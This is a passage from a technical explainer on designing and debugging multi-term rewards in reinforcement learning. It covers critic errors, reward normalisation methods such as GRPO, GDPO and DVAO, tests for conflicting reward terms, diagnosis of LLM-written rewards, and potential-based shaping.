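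These results are for the algorithms of 2023, with small networks of two hidden layers of 256 units each. McLean and colleagues later found that a larger critic helped SAC more than a larger policy did, which suggests that the size of the failure may depend on the critic's capacity.

### Clipping an extreme penalty

PPO uses its critic only to estimate advantages, but a reward term with rare extreme values can still make those estimates inaccurate. The critic minimises squared error, so an error of 1,000 on one return adds as much to the loss as errors of 1 on a million returns. A penalty on squared joint speed produces such extreme values whenever random exploration makes a joint spin fast.

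Zhang and colleagues tested a simple repair on two of their seven robots. They replaced the squared speed $e_v$ with $\min(e_v, 4)$ and left the position term alone:

$$r = r_0 - \beta \min(e_v, 4).$$

At $\beta = 1$, the penalty can then subtract at most 4 per step, or 400 from the discounted return with $\gamma = 0.99$. The following results come from one random seed. The return target is what the critic learns to predict.

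| Robot and speed penalty | Dwell time | Average return target | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot, none | 6.87 s | 31.9 | 320 |
| Pendubot, $\beta = 1$, no cap | 0.018 s | −928 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot, $\beta = 1$, capped | 5.72 s | −245 | 1,040 |
| Franka, none | 14.58 s | 94.5 | 0.495 |
| Franka, $\beta = 1$, no cap | 0.008 s | −819 | 1,090 |
| Franka, $\beta = 1$, capped | 9.46 s | −99.2 | 149 |

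Runs with five seeds confirmed that the cap greatly improved both robots' performance at this weight. It made little difference at small weights, where training already worked.

For the Pendubot, the critic's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is about 5,150 without the cap, more than five times the size of the average return. With the cap, it is 32, or 13% of the average return. When the critic's errors are in the thousands, the policy cannot learn from its estimates which of two similar actions brakes better.

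The results for the Franka arm are less clear. The typical error in its value estimates fell from 33 to 12, but its average return shrank proportionally more, so the error rose from 4% to 12% of the average return. Better value estimates may therefore not be the main reason for the arm's recovery. The cap also weakens the penalty, because once the squared speed exceeds 4, moving faster adds no further penalty. This makes a fast approach to the target worthwhile again. Rescaling the critic's targets without changing the reward would show how much of the gain comes from each effect.

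Absolute critic error is a poor measure for comparing runs. The humanoid's critic error rose at low penalty weights while its performance improved, because its returns grew and the same relative error became larger in absolute terms.

### Constant offsets

A reward can also require the critic to learn a large number that doesn't affect which action is best. If a task never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With $c = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic must learn an offset of 10,000 as well as the differences between states. An error of 0.1% in that offset is 10 units, enough to hide the effect of a lightly weighted term.

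Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured how shifting every reward by a constant affects training on 15 simulated control tasks without time limits. They trained SAC, TD3, PPO and DDPG (an older relative of TD3) with and without 100 added to every reward, then subtracted the constant before comparing results. On the version of the running task HalfCheetah that resets the robot when it flips over, the offset removed 96% of TD3's improvement over random actions, 93% of DDPG's, 70% of PPO's and 55% of SAC's. On the corresponding humanoid task, SAC, TD3 and DDPG ended up worse than random. Subtracting 100 from every reward did similar harm.

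Their remedy, reward centring, subtracts a running estimate $\bar R$ of the average reward before the critic learns from it. In its simplest form, the critic's error becomes

$$\delta = R - \bar R + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and the same error also adjusts $\bar R$. One shared number then carries most of the offset, so the network does not have to learn it separately for every state. With centring, the algorithms were no longer sensitive to the added constant. Even without an artificial offset, centring improved or maintained performance on all 15 tasks. SAC's average gain was 158%, but almost all of that came from a single swimming task.

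An offset of 100 is far larger than most designers would use, but ordinary reward terms contain smaller offsets. A bonus of 1 per step for staying upright can add as much as 100 to the value of every state from which the robot can remain upright. In tasks that end when the robot falls, the designer cannot simply remove this bonus, because it also gives the robot a reason to keep the episode going. A constant penalty can instead encourage the robot to fall early.

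### How one shared scale favours the larger reward

Normalisation is meant to keep updates at a manageable size. The usual method adds the rewards first and standardises the total, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO widely used for language models, does this without a critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

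$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad R_i = \sum_k w_k r_{k,i}.$$

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* that a reward's standard deviation scales its effective weight. Each reward can be written as $r_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k z_k$, where $\mu_k$ is its mean, $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation and $z_k$ its standardised value. Subtracting the mean of the weighted sum leaves $\sum_k w_k \sigma_k z_k$, so the effective weight on each standardised reward is $w_k\sigma_k$.

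Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ and a correlation of 0.995 with the first reward but only 0.10 with the second. An answer that does very well on the second reward can still receive a negative advantage because of an ordinary fluctuation in the first. Dividing the total by 10.05 changes the size of the update but not this imbalance.

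Whether the imbalance is a fault depends on what the designer meant by the weights. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that if the weights apply to the raw rewards, adding the rewards first is correct. A designer who values one joule of energy at a hundredth of a centimetre of accuracy wants that exchange rate to hold however much each quantity varies. The imbalance is a fault when the designer chose equal weights expecting both rewards to have equal influence.

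#### What standardising does to cancelled rewards

Standardising the summed reward causes a different problem when the rewards conflict. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.98, their sum has a variance of $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.98 = 0.04$ and a standard deviation of 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the remaining variation by five, including both real differences in quality between answers and any noise in the scoring.

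Like Adam's rescaling, standardising therefore lengthens a short combined gradient without making its direction more reliable. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward separately because combined normalisation amplifies noise in this way and lets large-scale rewards dominate. Separate normalisation during training raised their model's accuracy at answering questions about images by 2% on average.

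### Normalising each reward separately

The method they used comes from *GDPO*. It standardises each reward among the answers to one prompt, adds the results with the designer's weights, and standardises the sum across the whole batch:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k A_{k,i} - m}{s},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted sums in the batch. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 1, both rewards now have a correlation of 0.71 with the sum.

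Separate normalisation only partly solves the problem of cancellation, because it gives little protection when the rewards conflict across the whole task. If two rewards nearly cancel on only a few prompts, the batch's standard deviation stays close to normal and the noise on those prompts stays small. If they have a correlation of −0.98 on every prompt, $s$ is again 0.2 and the noise is again amplified by a factor of five.

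Normalising each reward separately also replaces one imbalance with another. The effective weight on each raw reward becomes $w_k/\sigma_k$, so a reward that hardly varies gains influence. Olaleye and colleagues describe a length reward that could only vary between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that met the main requirement. When all the answers to a prompt meet that requirement, normalisation stretches these small differences to the same spread as any other reward, and the model may learn from noise.

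Results for the method vary widely. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small language model to call software tools, using three rewards for accuracy, format and length. Normalising the rewards separately gave 44.6% accuracy on new prompts, compared with 39.7% for GRPO. With two or four rewards, GRPO did as well or slightly better.

*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse outcome in mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. A model with four billion parameters started at 25.8% accuracy. Training on the summed rewards raised this to 39.0%, but *GDPO*'s method lowered it to 13.4%, while 97.8% of answers met the length limit. A version that normalised each reward but omitted the final batch-level step reached 38.8%, so that step seems to have caused the drop. On tool use, the full method did slightly better than summing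 the rewards. Equal weights thus led to opposite priorities depending on how the algorithm normalised the rewards.

### Methods that account for correlation

*DVAO* replaces the fixed weights with weights that depend on how much each reward varies:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k \tilde w_k A_{k,i} = \frac{\sum_k w_k (r_{k,i} - \mu_k)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}.$$

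The last expression shows that *DVAO* restores the balance of the raw sum. *DVAO* differs from GRPO only in the denominator, which adds the separate standard deviations and so does not shrink when the rewards cancel. With equal weights of 1, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of −0.98, GRPO divides by 0.2 and *DVAO* by 2. Prompts on which the rewards conflict therefore have less influence on the update than under GRPO. Jiang and colleagues prove that *DVAO*'s advantage is never larger than GRPO's, and equals it only when all the rewards are perfectly correlated.

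In the mathematics test, this method reached 42.2% accuracy, with 99.9% of answers within the length limit. It also had the best average scores on tool use. It does not help when one reward has a much larger scale than another, since standard deviations of 10 and 1 still give weights of 0.91 and 0.09. The rewards in these experiments all lay between 0 and 1.

Whitening deals with rewards that overlap. When two rewards rise and fall together, their sum counts the shared part twice. In Olaleye and colleagues' test with two rewards, the correlation averaged about 0.64. Written weights of 1 and 0.5 then acted like 1 and 0.73 on the underlying uncorrelated signals. To undo this, they multiply the vector $A$ of normalised rewards by the inverse square root of the correlation matrix $\Sigma$ before adding:

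$$A_{\text{total}} = w^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} A.$$

The correction can turn a reward into a penalty. For weights $a > b > 0$, the lighter reward receives a negative weight once the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, this limit is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the two normalised rewards become 2.94 and −2.01. Olaleye and colleagues observed this effect in a mathematics task where only correct answers could earn the format reward. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training while accuracy kept rising, because the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

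Their tool-calling results also give little reason to adopt whitening. With three rewards, it raised the training reward by 3.8% over *GDPO*'s method in all seven seeds, but accuracy on new prompts did not improve. With four rewards, accuracy on new prompts fell by about three percentage points. The whitening method also normalised across the batch instead of within each prompt, so the gain in training reward may not have come from whitening.

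Bai and colleagues improved results by combining whitening with a more robust way of scoring answers. Ordinary standardisation can concentrate the update on one answer. If only one of eight answers succeeds, it receives half of the total absolute advantage. Their scoring method sorts the answers by reward, compresses large gaps between neighbours, and maps the resulting positions onto a bell curve. On an instruction-following test, this step alone raised the score from *GDPO*'s 78.6 to 81.7. Whitening alone gave 81.3, and both together gave 83.6. The combined method scored lower on a creative-writing test, at 21.5 compared with 24.0.

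Most of these studies concern rewards that overlap, but a robot's task and penalty terms often conflict. Whitening affects conflicting terms quite differently. At a correlation of −0.98, it changes weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to 3.75 and 3.32, a ratio of about 53 to 47, which almost erases the designer's preference for the first reward. Near-equal weights let both rewards improve a little, but a designer who deliberately accepted a loss on one term would not get the intended trade-off.

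### Normalisation in robot training

PPO software for robots also commonly standardises advantages, usually after adding the reward terms and across a large batch of states. The same arithmetic applies, so a large energy term can outweigh a small accuracy term, and standardising can restore the size of an update in which the two nearly cancel. The methods above may plausibly affect robots in similar ways, but results from language models cannot establish how large the effects would be. The lava experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* does show, outside language, that combining rewards before rather than after computing advantages can change how an agent responds to a weight.

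Normalising each term separately can also shift the balance between them as a robot learns to move more smoothly. Suppose the standard deviation of its jerk penalty falls from 1 to 0.1 while that of the task term stays the same. The penalty's effective weight on the raw reward, $w_k/\sigma_k$, becomes ten times as large, even though $w_k$ has not changed. The policy may then give up some task performance to reduce the little jerk that remains. This could cause drift late in training that would not appear in a record of the weights the designer set. Standardising only the total reward changes the size of the update steps but keeps the ratio between the terms' weights fixed.

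### Collapse near a reward threshold

Critic errors can also destroy a working policy, even without normalisation. *Zero Collapse* shows this in a simulated auction where the reward changes abruptly. A bid above 5 wins and the agent pays what it bid, while a bid below 5 wins nothing. A lower winning bid earns more because the agent pays less, so the best bid is just above 5, where a small error can lose the auction.

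A policy that crosses the threshold loses the data it needs to get back across it. Suppose the bids are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, as at the start of training, and the agent makes 250 bids between updates. With a mean bid of 4, about six of them still win. With a mean of 3, the agent makes a winning bid only about once every 126 updates. The policy can recover in principle, but it may show no improvement for the rest of the run.

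Near one collapse of an actor-critic agent, the researchers found that errors in the critic's estimates of future value had made losing bids on one side of the threshold look better than winning bids on the other. The update therefore pushed the policy towards losing bids. A robot could face a similar threshold if an energy penalty makes it lift its feet only just high enough to clear a step.

Such a collapse would look like the effect of an excessive penalty in the separate reward terms, since spending and the value of winning both fall to zero. But lowering the weight on payments would not remove the cause, because the best bid would still lie just above the threshold and an inaccurate critic could still push the policy below it.

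The researchers instead limited how far each update could move the parameters. With this limit, a simple policy-gradient method without a critic kept a high reward in all three seeds at every setting they tried. A smoother function at the policy network's output also prevented collapse at some learning rates. Some actor-critic runs still collapsed with the limit in place, because limiting the size of an update does not correct its direction if that direction is wrong.

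## How to detect that reward terms conflict

A curve of total reward looks much the same whether a robot has found the best compromise between the reward terms or has stopped attempting its task. Better tests range from a few minutes of arithmetic before training to dozens of extra training runs after a failure.

### Ranking trajectories before training

The easiest test needs no learning algorithm. The designer describes a few possible trajectories (records of what happens in an episode), ranks them from best to worst, and calculates the return of each. If a worse trajectory has a higher return than a better one, the reward has a fault.

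*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. It compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards with enough detail for the calculation, seven gave the drive that crashed a higher total than staying parked. In a simple example from Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while a parked car earns 0.

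The other two rewards ranked the drives correctly but tolerated far too many crashes. Suppose a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds with probability $p$ then does as well as a parked one when

$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0, \qquad \text{so } p = 5/6.$$

A car that crashes on just under one trip in six therefore earns more than one that stays parked. The penalty would have to be 9,990 for a parked car to earn more than one that crashes more than once in 1,000 trips. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues roughly estimated.

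The same test works for a robot arm. In this invented example, the task term counts the steps that the hand spends at the target, and the penalty term is the negative of the total squared speed. The rows list the trajectories from the designer's most preferred to least preferred. A failed attempt comes last because it uses energy without completing the task.

| Trajectory | Task term | Penalty term | Return at penalty weight 0.1 | At weight 1 | At weight 4 |
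|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth reach | 60 | −20 | 58 | 40 | −20 |
| Clumsy reach | 20 | −50 | 15 | −30 | −180 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0 | −40 | −4 | −40 | −160 |

At a weight of 0.1, the returns match the designer's ranking. At a weight of 1, standing still has a higher return than a clumsy success, and at 4 it has a higher return than even a smooth one.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) turns this comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The three weights above score 1, 0.67 and 0. In a test with 11 practitioners, they chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score. The test used a simple simulated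 problem, so it is weak evidence that the score helps with robots that have many reward terms.

The ranking test catches wrong priorities only among trajectories the designer thinks of. Deliberately searching for bad behaviour that scores well can reveal others. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives examples from the walking and crawling rewards in *HumanoidBench*, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned at least 75% of the reference reward.

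### Comparing standing still with a clumsy attempt

A reward can rank every trajectory correctly and still discourage an agent from attempting the task early in training, when it succeeds too rarely to break even. At a weight of 0.1, a clumsy success in the table earns 15 and a near miss earns −4, so the agent breaks even at a success rate of 4/19, or about 21%.

To test for this, the designer can run the untrained policy for a few hundred episodes and compare its average return, including failures, with the return for standing still. The comparison does not show whether the robot will improve enough to exceed that return before it learns to stand still.

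### Looking for profitable loops

A loop is a fault if the robot can return to where it started and keep the reward it collected on the way. Knox describes a grid world that gives 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every other step. An agent that alternates between stepping forward and stepping back earns 1 every two steps indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted return is about 50, compared with 9.6 for walking straight to a goal ten steps away.

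To find such loops, the designer can add up the reward over any stretch of a recorded trajectory that begins and ends in nearly the same state. A positive sum is a warning sign unless the robot is doing its job, such as holding its hand at the target. Rewards for approaching a target often create loops when moving away is not penalized. If the penalty for moving away equals the reward for moving closer, the undiscounted sum around a loop is zero. Potential-based shaping rewards extend this idea to discounted returns.

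The search misses loops that no recorded trajectory contains, so it is worth repeating once training has begun. Knox and colleagues suggest editing a suspicious trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages that behaviour.

### Logging each term separately

Once training starts, the simplest test is to plot each term separately, before and after weighting, next to a measure of success that is not part of the reward. The plots show when one term rises as another falls. Averages per time step are safer than totals per episode, because a robot that falls early uses less energy in total, which makes its energy penalty appear to improve.

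A separate log covers only the quantities the designer chose to measure. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well on its reference reward for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Videos do not reliably reveal such problems. Two people rated whether robots had completed their tasks, and their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks, where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see.

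A log also doesn't show the cause of a failure. A task term near zero could mean that a penalty discourages attempts, that the robot has never found the target, or that it lacks a sensor reading it needs.

### Learning one value estimate per term

A critic with a separate output for each reward term estimates the future reward from each one. MacGlashan and colleagues built SAC-D, a version of SAC with this kind of critic. Each output learns from its own reward term, and the policy trains on the weighted sum of the outputs.

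A direct conversion of SAC performed significantly worse than the original, so the researchers made two changes. Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates separately for each term makes the sum too low, so SAC-D takes all its estimates from the critic with the lower total. SAC-D also adjusts the critic's training so that errors on one term do not interfere with learning on another. With both changes, it slightly outperformed SAC across eight simulated tasks.

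Comparing the critic's estimate for each reward term with the return the agent later receives from that term can reveal errors in the critic. In a simulated spacecraft landing, the estimate for the landing bonus became constant after touchdown. The simulator gave the bonus many steps later, and the observations did not change in the meantime, so the critic could not predict how soon the bonus would arrive. Adding an observation for the time since the spacecraft stopped moving largely fixed the problem. The estimate for the crash penalty was sometimes positive, although a penalty cannot be positive. A critic that estimated only the total return would have hidden both errors.

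#### The influence metric

An estimate can be large without affecting what the agent does. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure how much the preferred change of action would differ if a term were missing:

$$I_i = \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i} \rVert.$$

Here $\nabla_a Q$ is the direction in which a change of action raises the estimated value fastest, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the estimate without term $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Since $Q - Q_{\neg i} = w_i Q_i$, the formula simplifies to

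$$I_i = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert \nabla_a Q_i \rVert.$$

A reward term's influence is how steeply its weighted value changes with the action. A bonus for staying upright that is worth 100 whatever the robot does next has no influence. If the task value has a slope of 0.1 and the penalty value has a slope of 0.9, the penalty has 90% of the total influence, even if the task value is much larger.

For the two-legged walker on rough ground, this measure showed that the penalty for falling had the most influence. At the same time, the returns and estimated value for forward progress were both close to zero, so the walker was making little progress and its value estimate predicted little. The researchers concluded that the penalty was inhibiting exploration. To test this, they started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the walker made significantly more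 forward progress in the first 200,000 updates.

The test supports the diagnosis, but the penalty only delayed learning. SAC-D eventually learned good policies on this task with the original weights too.

Influence has no sign, so two terms can both have high influence because they agree. The cosine between $\nabla_a Q_1$ and $\nabla_a Q_2$ would show whether the terms favour opposite changes of action. Computing influence also requires estimates of $Q$, whereas PPO's critic usually estimates only $V$.

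### Counting conflicting gradients

A designer using PPO can measure conflict in the policy update. Munn and colleagues give the critic one output per reward term, then use each output to calculate that term's advantage and, from the advantage, its policy gradient. The designer can then count how many pairs of gradients conflict. In their experiments, a method that removes the conflicting parts of the gradients helped more on tasks with more conflict.

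The number of pairs with a negative cosine is only meaningful relative to the total number of pairs. A reward with 11 terms has 55 pairs, and if its gradient estimates were pure independent noise, about half of those pairs would have a negative cosine. A simple check for noise is to split each batch of experience in two and calculate every term's gradient on both halves. If a term's two gradients do not point in roughly the same direction, its cosines with other terms are unreliable.

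The gradient count can miss conflicts in particular states. If speed helps the task in half of all states and harms it in the other half, the effects can cancel in the average gradient.

### Counting samples with opposite advantages

*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures conflict one sample at a time. It trains language models with several rewards and calculates a separate advantage for each answer under each reward. The conflict ratio is the share of answers that have a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. Calculating it requires no extra gradients, so it takes less compute than comparing gradients.

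The ratio rises with the number of rewards even when the rewards are unrelated. If advantages are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected ratio for $K$ rewards is $1 - 2^{1-K}$, which is 50% for two rewards, 75% for three and 99.9% for eleven. For a robot with many reward terms, the designer should therefore compute the ratio for each pair and compare it with 50%.

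The ratio also treats small and large disagreements alike. Liu and colleagues offer a finer measure, the share of the weighted advantages that survives when they are added:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i w_i A_i\right|}{\sum_i |w_i A_i|}.$$

With equal weights, advantages of 1 and −0.1 give 0.82, so most of the signal remains. Advantages of 1 and −0.9 give 0.05, so nearly all of the signal cancels. The simpler rule counts both samples as conflicts.

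Conflict ratios changed during training and differed between models. On a tool-calling task, conflict was high early on and soon fell in some models, but lasted longer or peaked later in others. Conflict between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training. A single measurement can therefore miss a conflict or exaggerate it. Nobody has shown that the ratio behaves the same way for robots, although PPO with one critic output per term would provide the advantages needed to compute it.

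### Why a negative cosine does not prove harm

A well-trained policy can show the strongest possible conflict. When the weighted sum of two terms reaches its maximum, the combined gradient is zero:

$$w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 = 0, \qquad \text{so } g_1 = -\frac{w_2}{w_1}\,g_2.$$

When training has converged, the gradients of the weighted reward terms sum to zero. With two terms, any nonzero gradients therefore point in exactly opposite directions, and their cosine is −1. With more terms, each term with a nonzero gradient must conflict with at least one other. These conflicts mean only that the robot can no longer improve one term without giving up some of another.

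Whether that exchange is harmful depends on what the terms measure. Knox and colleagues point out that trading one desired outcome for another can improve the overall result. For example, a car that burns more fuel to avoid a collision does better overall, provided that the reward weights are right. Giving up a desired outcome to collect more shaping reward does not improve the overall result.

The cosine can also fail to reveal serious harm. In the two-context model of ray interference, the cosine is −1/2 both when learning is fast and when it has almost stopped. If an arm stands still and never earns task reward, the task gradient may be almost entirely noise, and its cosine with the penalty gradient carries no information. The penalty caused the harm earlier, while the arm was still attempting the task.

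A stronger sign of harm is a known policy that earns a higher total reward under the same weights. To look for one, the designer can score earlier versions of the policy, a hand-written controller, or a policy trained on the task term alone. If any of them scores higher, the current policy is not the best compromise between the terms, regardless of the cosine between their gradients.

### Removing or rescaling one term and retraining

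Retraining with one reward term changed measures that term's effect, whereas the tests during training only find associations. The designer removes the term or rescales its weight and keeps everything else the same, including the random seeds. Total rewards computed with different weights are not comparable, so the designer should compare the runs on task success and the unweighted value of each term.

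This test takes the most compute. Removing each of 11 terms in turn with five seeds, plus five runs with the original reward, takes 60 training runs. The earlier tests can narrow the list to one or two terms.

Removing terms one at a time can miss a problem that two of them share. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both terms penalise damage to the car, so removing only one may change little. A designer who suspects such an overlap should remove both terms together.

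Repeated retraining also risks fitting the reward to one algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and Knox reports that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In the team's experiments, rewards that worked best with one algorithm, setting or task could do worse with another. Testing the final reward with a different algorithm or longer training can reveal this. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when the agent's behaviour shows that the original definition of success was wrong.

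### Diagnosing rewards that language models wrote

Language models can now write reward functions and revise them after looking at training results. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple automatic diagnoses improve the revisions. Most of the tasks were small grid worlds, such as DoorKey, where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

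The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 first wrote a shaping reward. PPO trained on it for 500 episodes, and the software then checked for three patterns:

- If the average reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20%, it warned that the agent might be collecting shaping reward without doing the task.
- If success and average reward were both below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak.
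- If success had improved by less than 5% after more than 1,000 episodes, it warned of a plateau. This rule could never apply in the 500-episode trials.

The model received the warnings, the results and its old code, and wrote a new reward. After up to three revisions, a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes. One of the faulty rewards gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. A check before training could have caught this kind of reward-earning loop.

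Control experiments tested which part of the feedback mattered. In one, the model received only the numbers. In another, it also received a fixed list of common mistakes, but no warning about the reward it had just written. The table gives average success over about ten seeds.

| Reward | DoorKey (8×8 grid) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First version from the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
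| Revised using numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using the full diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list accounts for much of the improvement, and the remaining gaps between it and the full diagnosis could be due to chance. The researchers compared diagnosed revisions with a first version that also came with the list and complete instructions, using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trying several candidate rewards and keeping the best worked about as well as diagnosis when both used the same number of model calls and training episodes.

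The rules also raised false alarms. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the first rule, though with only three seeds. The failure was clearer in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot task with no definition of success. The recorded success rate was therefore always zero, so the first rule triggered in every round, and the language model then removed useful parts of the reward. The final policy scored 525, compared with 882 for ordinary training on the standard reward with the same number of episodes. Replacing the rule with a check for falling or stagnant returns stopped the false alarms but did not improve the results.

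More detailed feedback does not reliably help language models design rewards either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 changes to how the models write, test and select rewards, using nine simulated control tasks. Only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and judging rewards by task success. Giving the model separate results for every reward term did not clearly help. People may still find these results useful, since the experiment tested only language models.

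### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the arm from the earlier table trains with a penalty weight of 0.1. At first it attempts the task in every episode and succeeds clumsily in 5% of them. The log then develops as follows:

| Updates | Episodes with an attempt | Task term | Weighted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1.00 | −4.05 | −3.05 |
| 500 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.81 | −0.61 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

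The total reward looks flat on a plot scaled to show the 58 points that a smooth reach earns. Plotting the terms separately shows that the penalty has improved by about 4 points while the task term has fallen almost to zero.

In the hand-made trajectories, a smooth reach earns 58 and standing still earns 0, so the weight is not too high for a skilled arm. But the arm's success rate was 5%, well below the 21% it needed to gain from trying. This could explain why it made fewer attempts. If it had simply failed to find the target, it could have kept moving.

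Value estimates can help show whether the penalty discouraged the arm from attempting the task. If it did, the penalty's influence should be high early in training while the estimated task value stays near zero. The gradients from the first few hundred updates may also show a conflict, but by update 2,000 the arm attempts the task so rarely that neither the task gradient nor its cosine similarity with the penalty gradient is reliable.

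The decisive test is to retrain without the penalty, using the same seeds. If the arm still does not learn, the penalty is not the only problem, and the designer should check the task reward, the observations and the exploration noise. If it does learn, the designer should score the new policy with the original penalty weight. For example, if the arm spends 70 steps at the target with a total squared speed of 150, it earns $70 - 15 = 55$, far more than it would by standing still. In that case the original reward already favoured reaching the target, but the penalty kept the arm from learning how, so adding the penalty later is a sensible repair. If the new policy scores below zero instead, the designer needs to check whether a smoother policy could score above zero before concluding that the weight was too high.

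## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In Knox's grid world, each step towards the goal gives a reward of 1 and each step away gives 0, so pacing back and forth has a discounted return of about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If reaching the goal gives a further 10 and ends the episode, walking straight there from three steps away returns only 12.8. The best policy for this reward therefore never reaches the goal. The reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 49 to make finishing the better choice.

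Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*). According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure motivated the theorem on safe shaping rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

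### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

The theorem concerns shaping rewards built from a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a score. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the discounted change in the score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding $F$ to any reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, however good or bad the scores are. To prove this, write out the discounted sum of the shaping rewards along a trajectory:

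$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\bigr] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After $T$ steps, the sum is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the scores are bounded and the task never ends, the first part shrinks to zero. The remaining part, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore receives the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

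In the pacing example, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal. The agent starts at distance 3, and $\gamma$ is 0.99.

| Behaviour | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted shaping total | Total with goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 | 3 | 12.8 |
| Pace between distances 3 and 2 | 1.02, −0.97, 1.02, −0.97, … | 3 | 3 |
| Stand still | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, … | 3 | 3 |

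Pacing forever earns a shaping total of exactly 3, the same as any other endless path that stays within a bounded distance. A single lap still earns 0.05 before discounting. As Bahrpeyma points out, a loop can have a nonzero value under the theorem, but an agent can't raise its total by looping. A training log that adds up rewards without discounting can obscure this. It would show 9.7 points of shaping reward for standing still for 324 steps, compared with 3.03 for walking to the goal.

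Since the expected shaping return is the same for every policy, its exact gradient is zero. A potential-based term therefore cannot conflict with the task term, and multiplying its weight by ten does not change the exact update. Shaping also leaves the advantage unchanged, because it lowers both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$.

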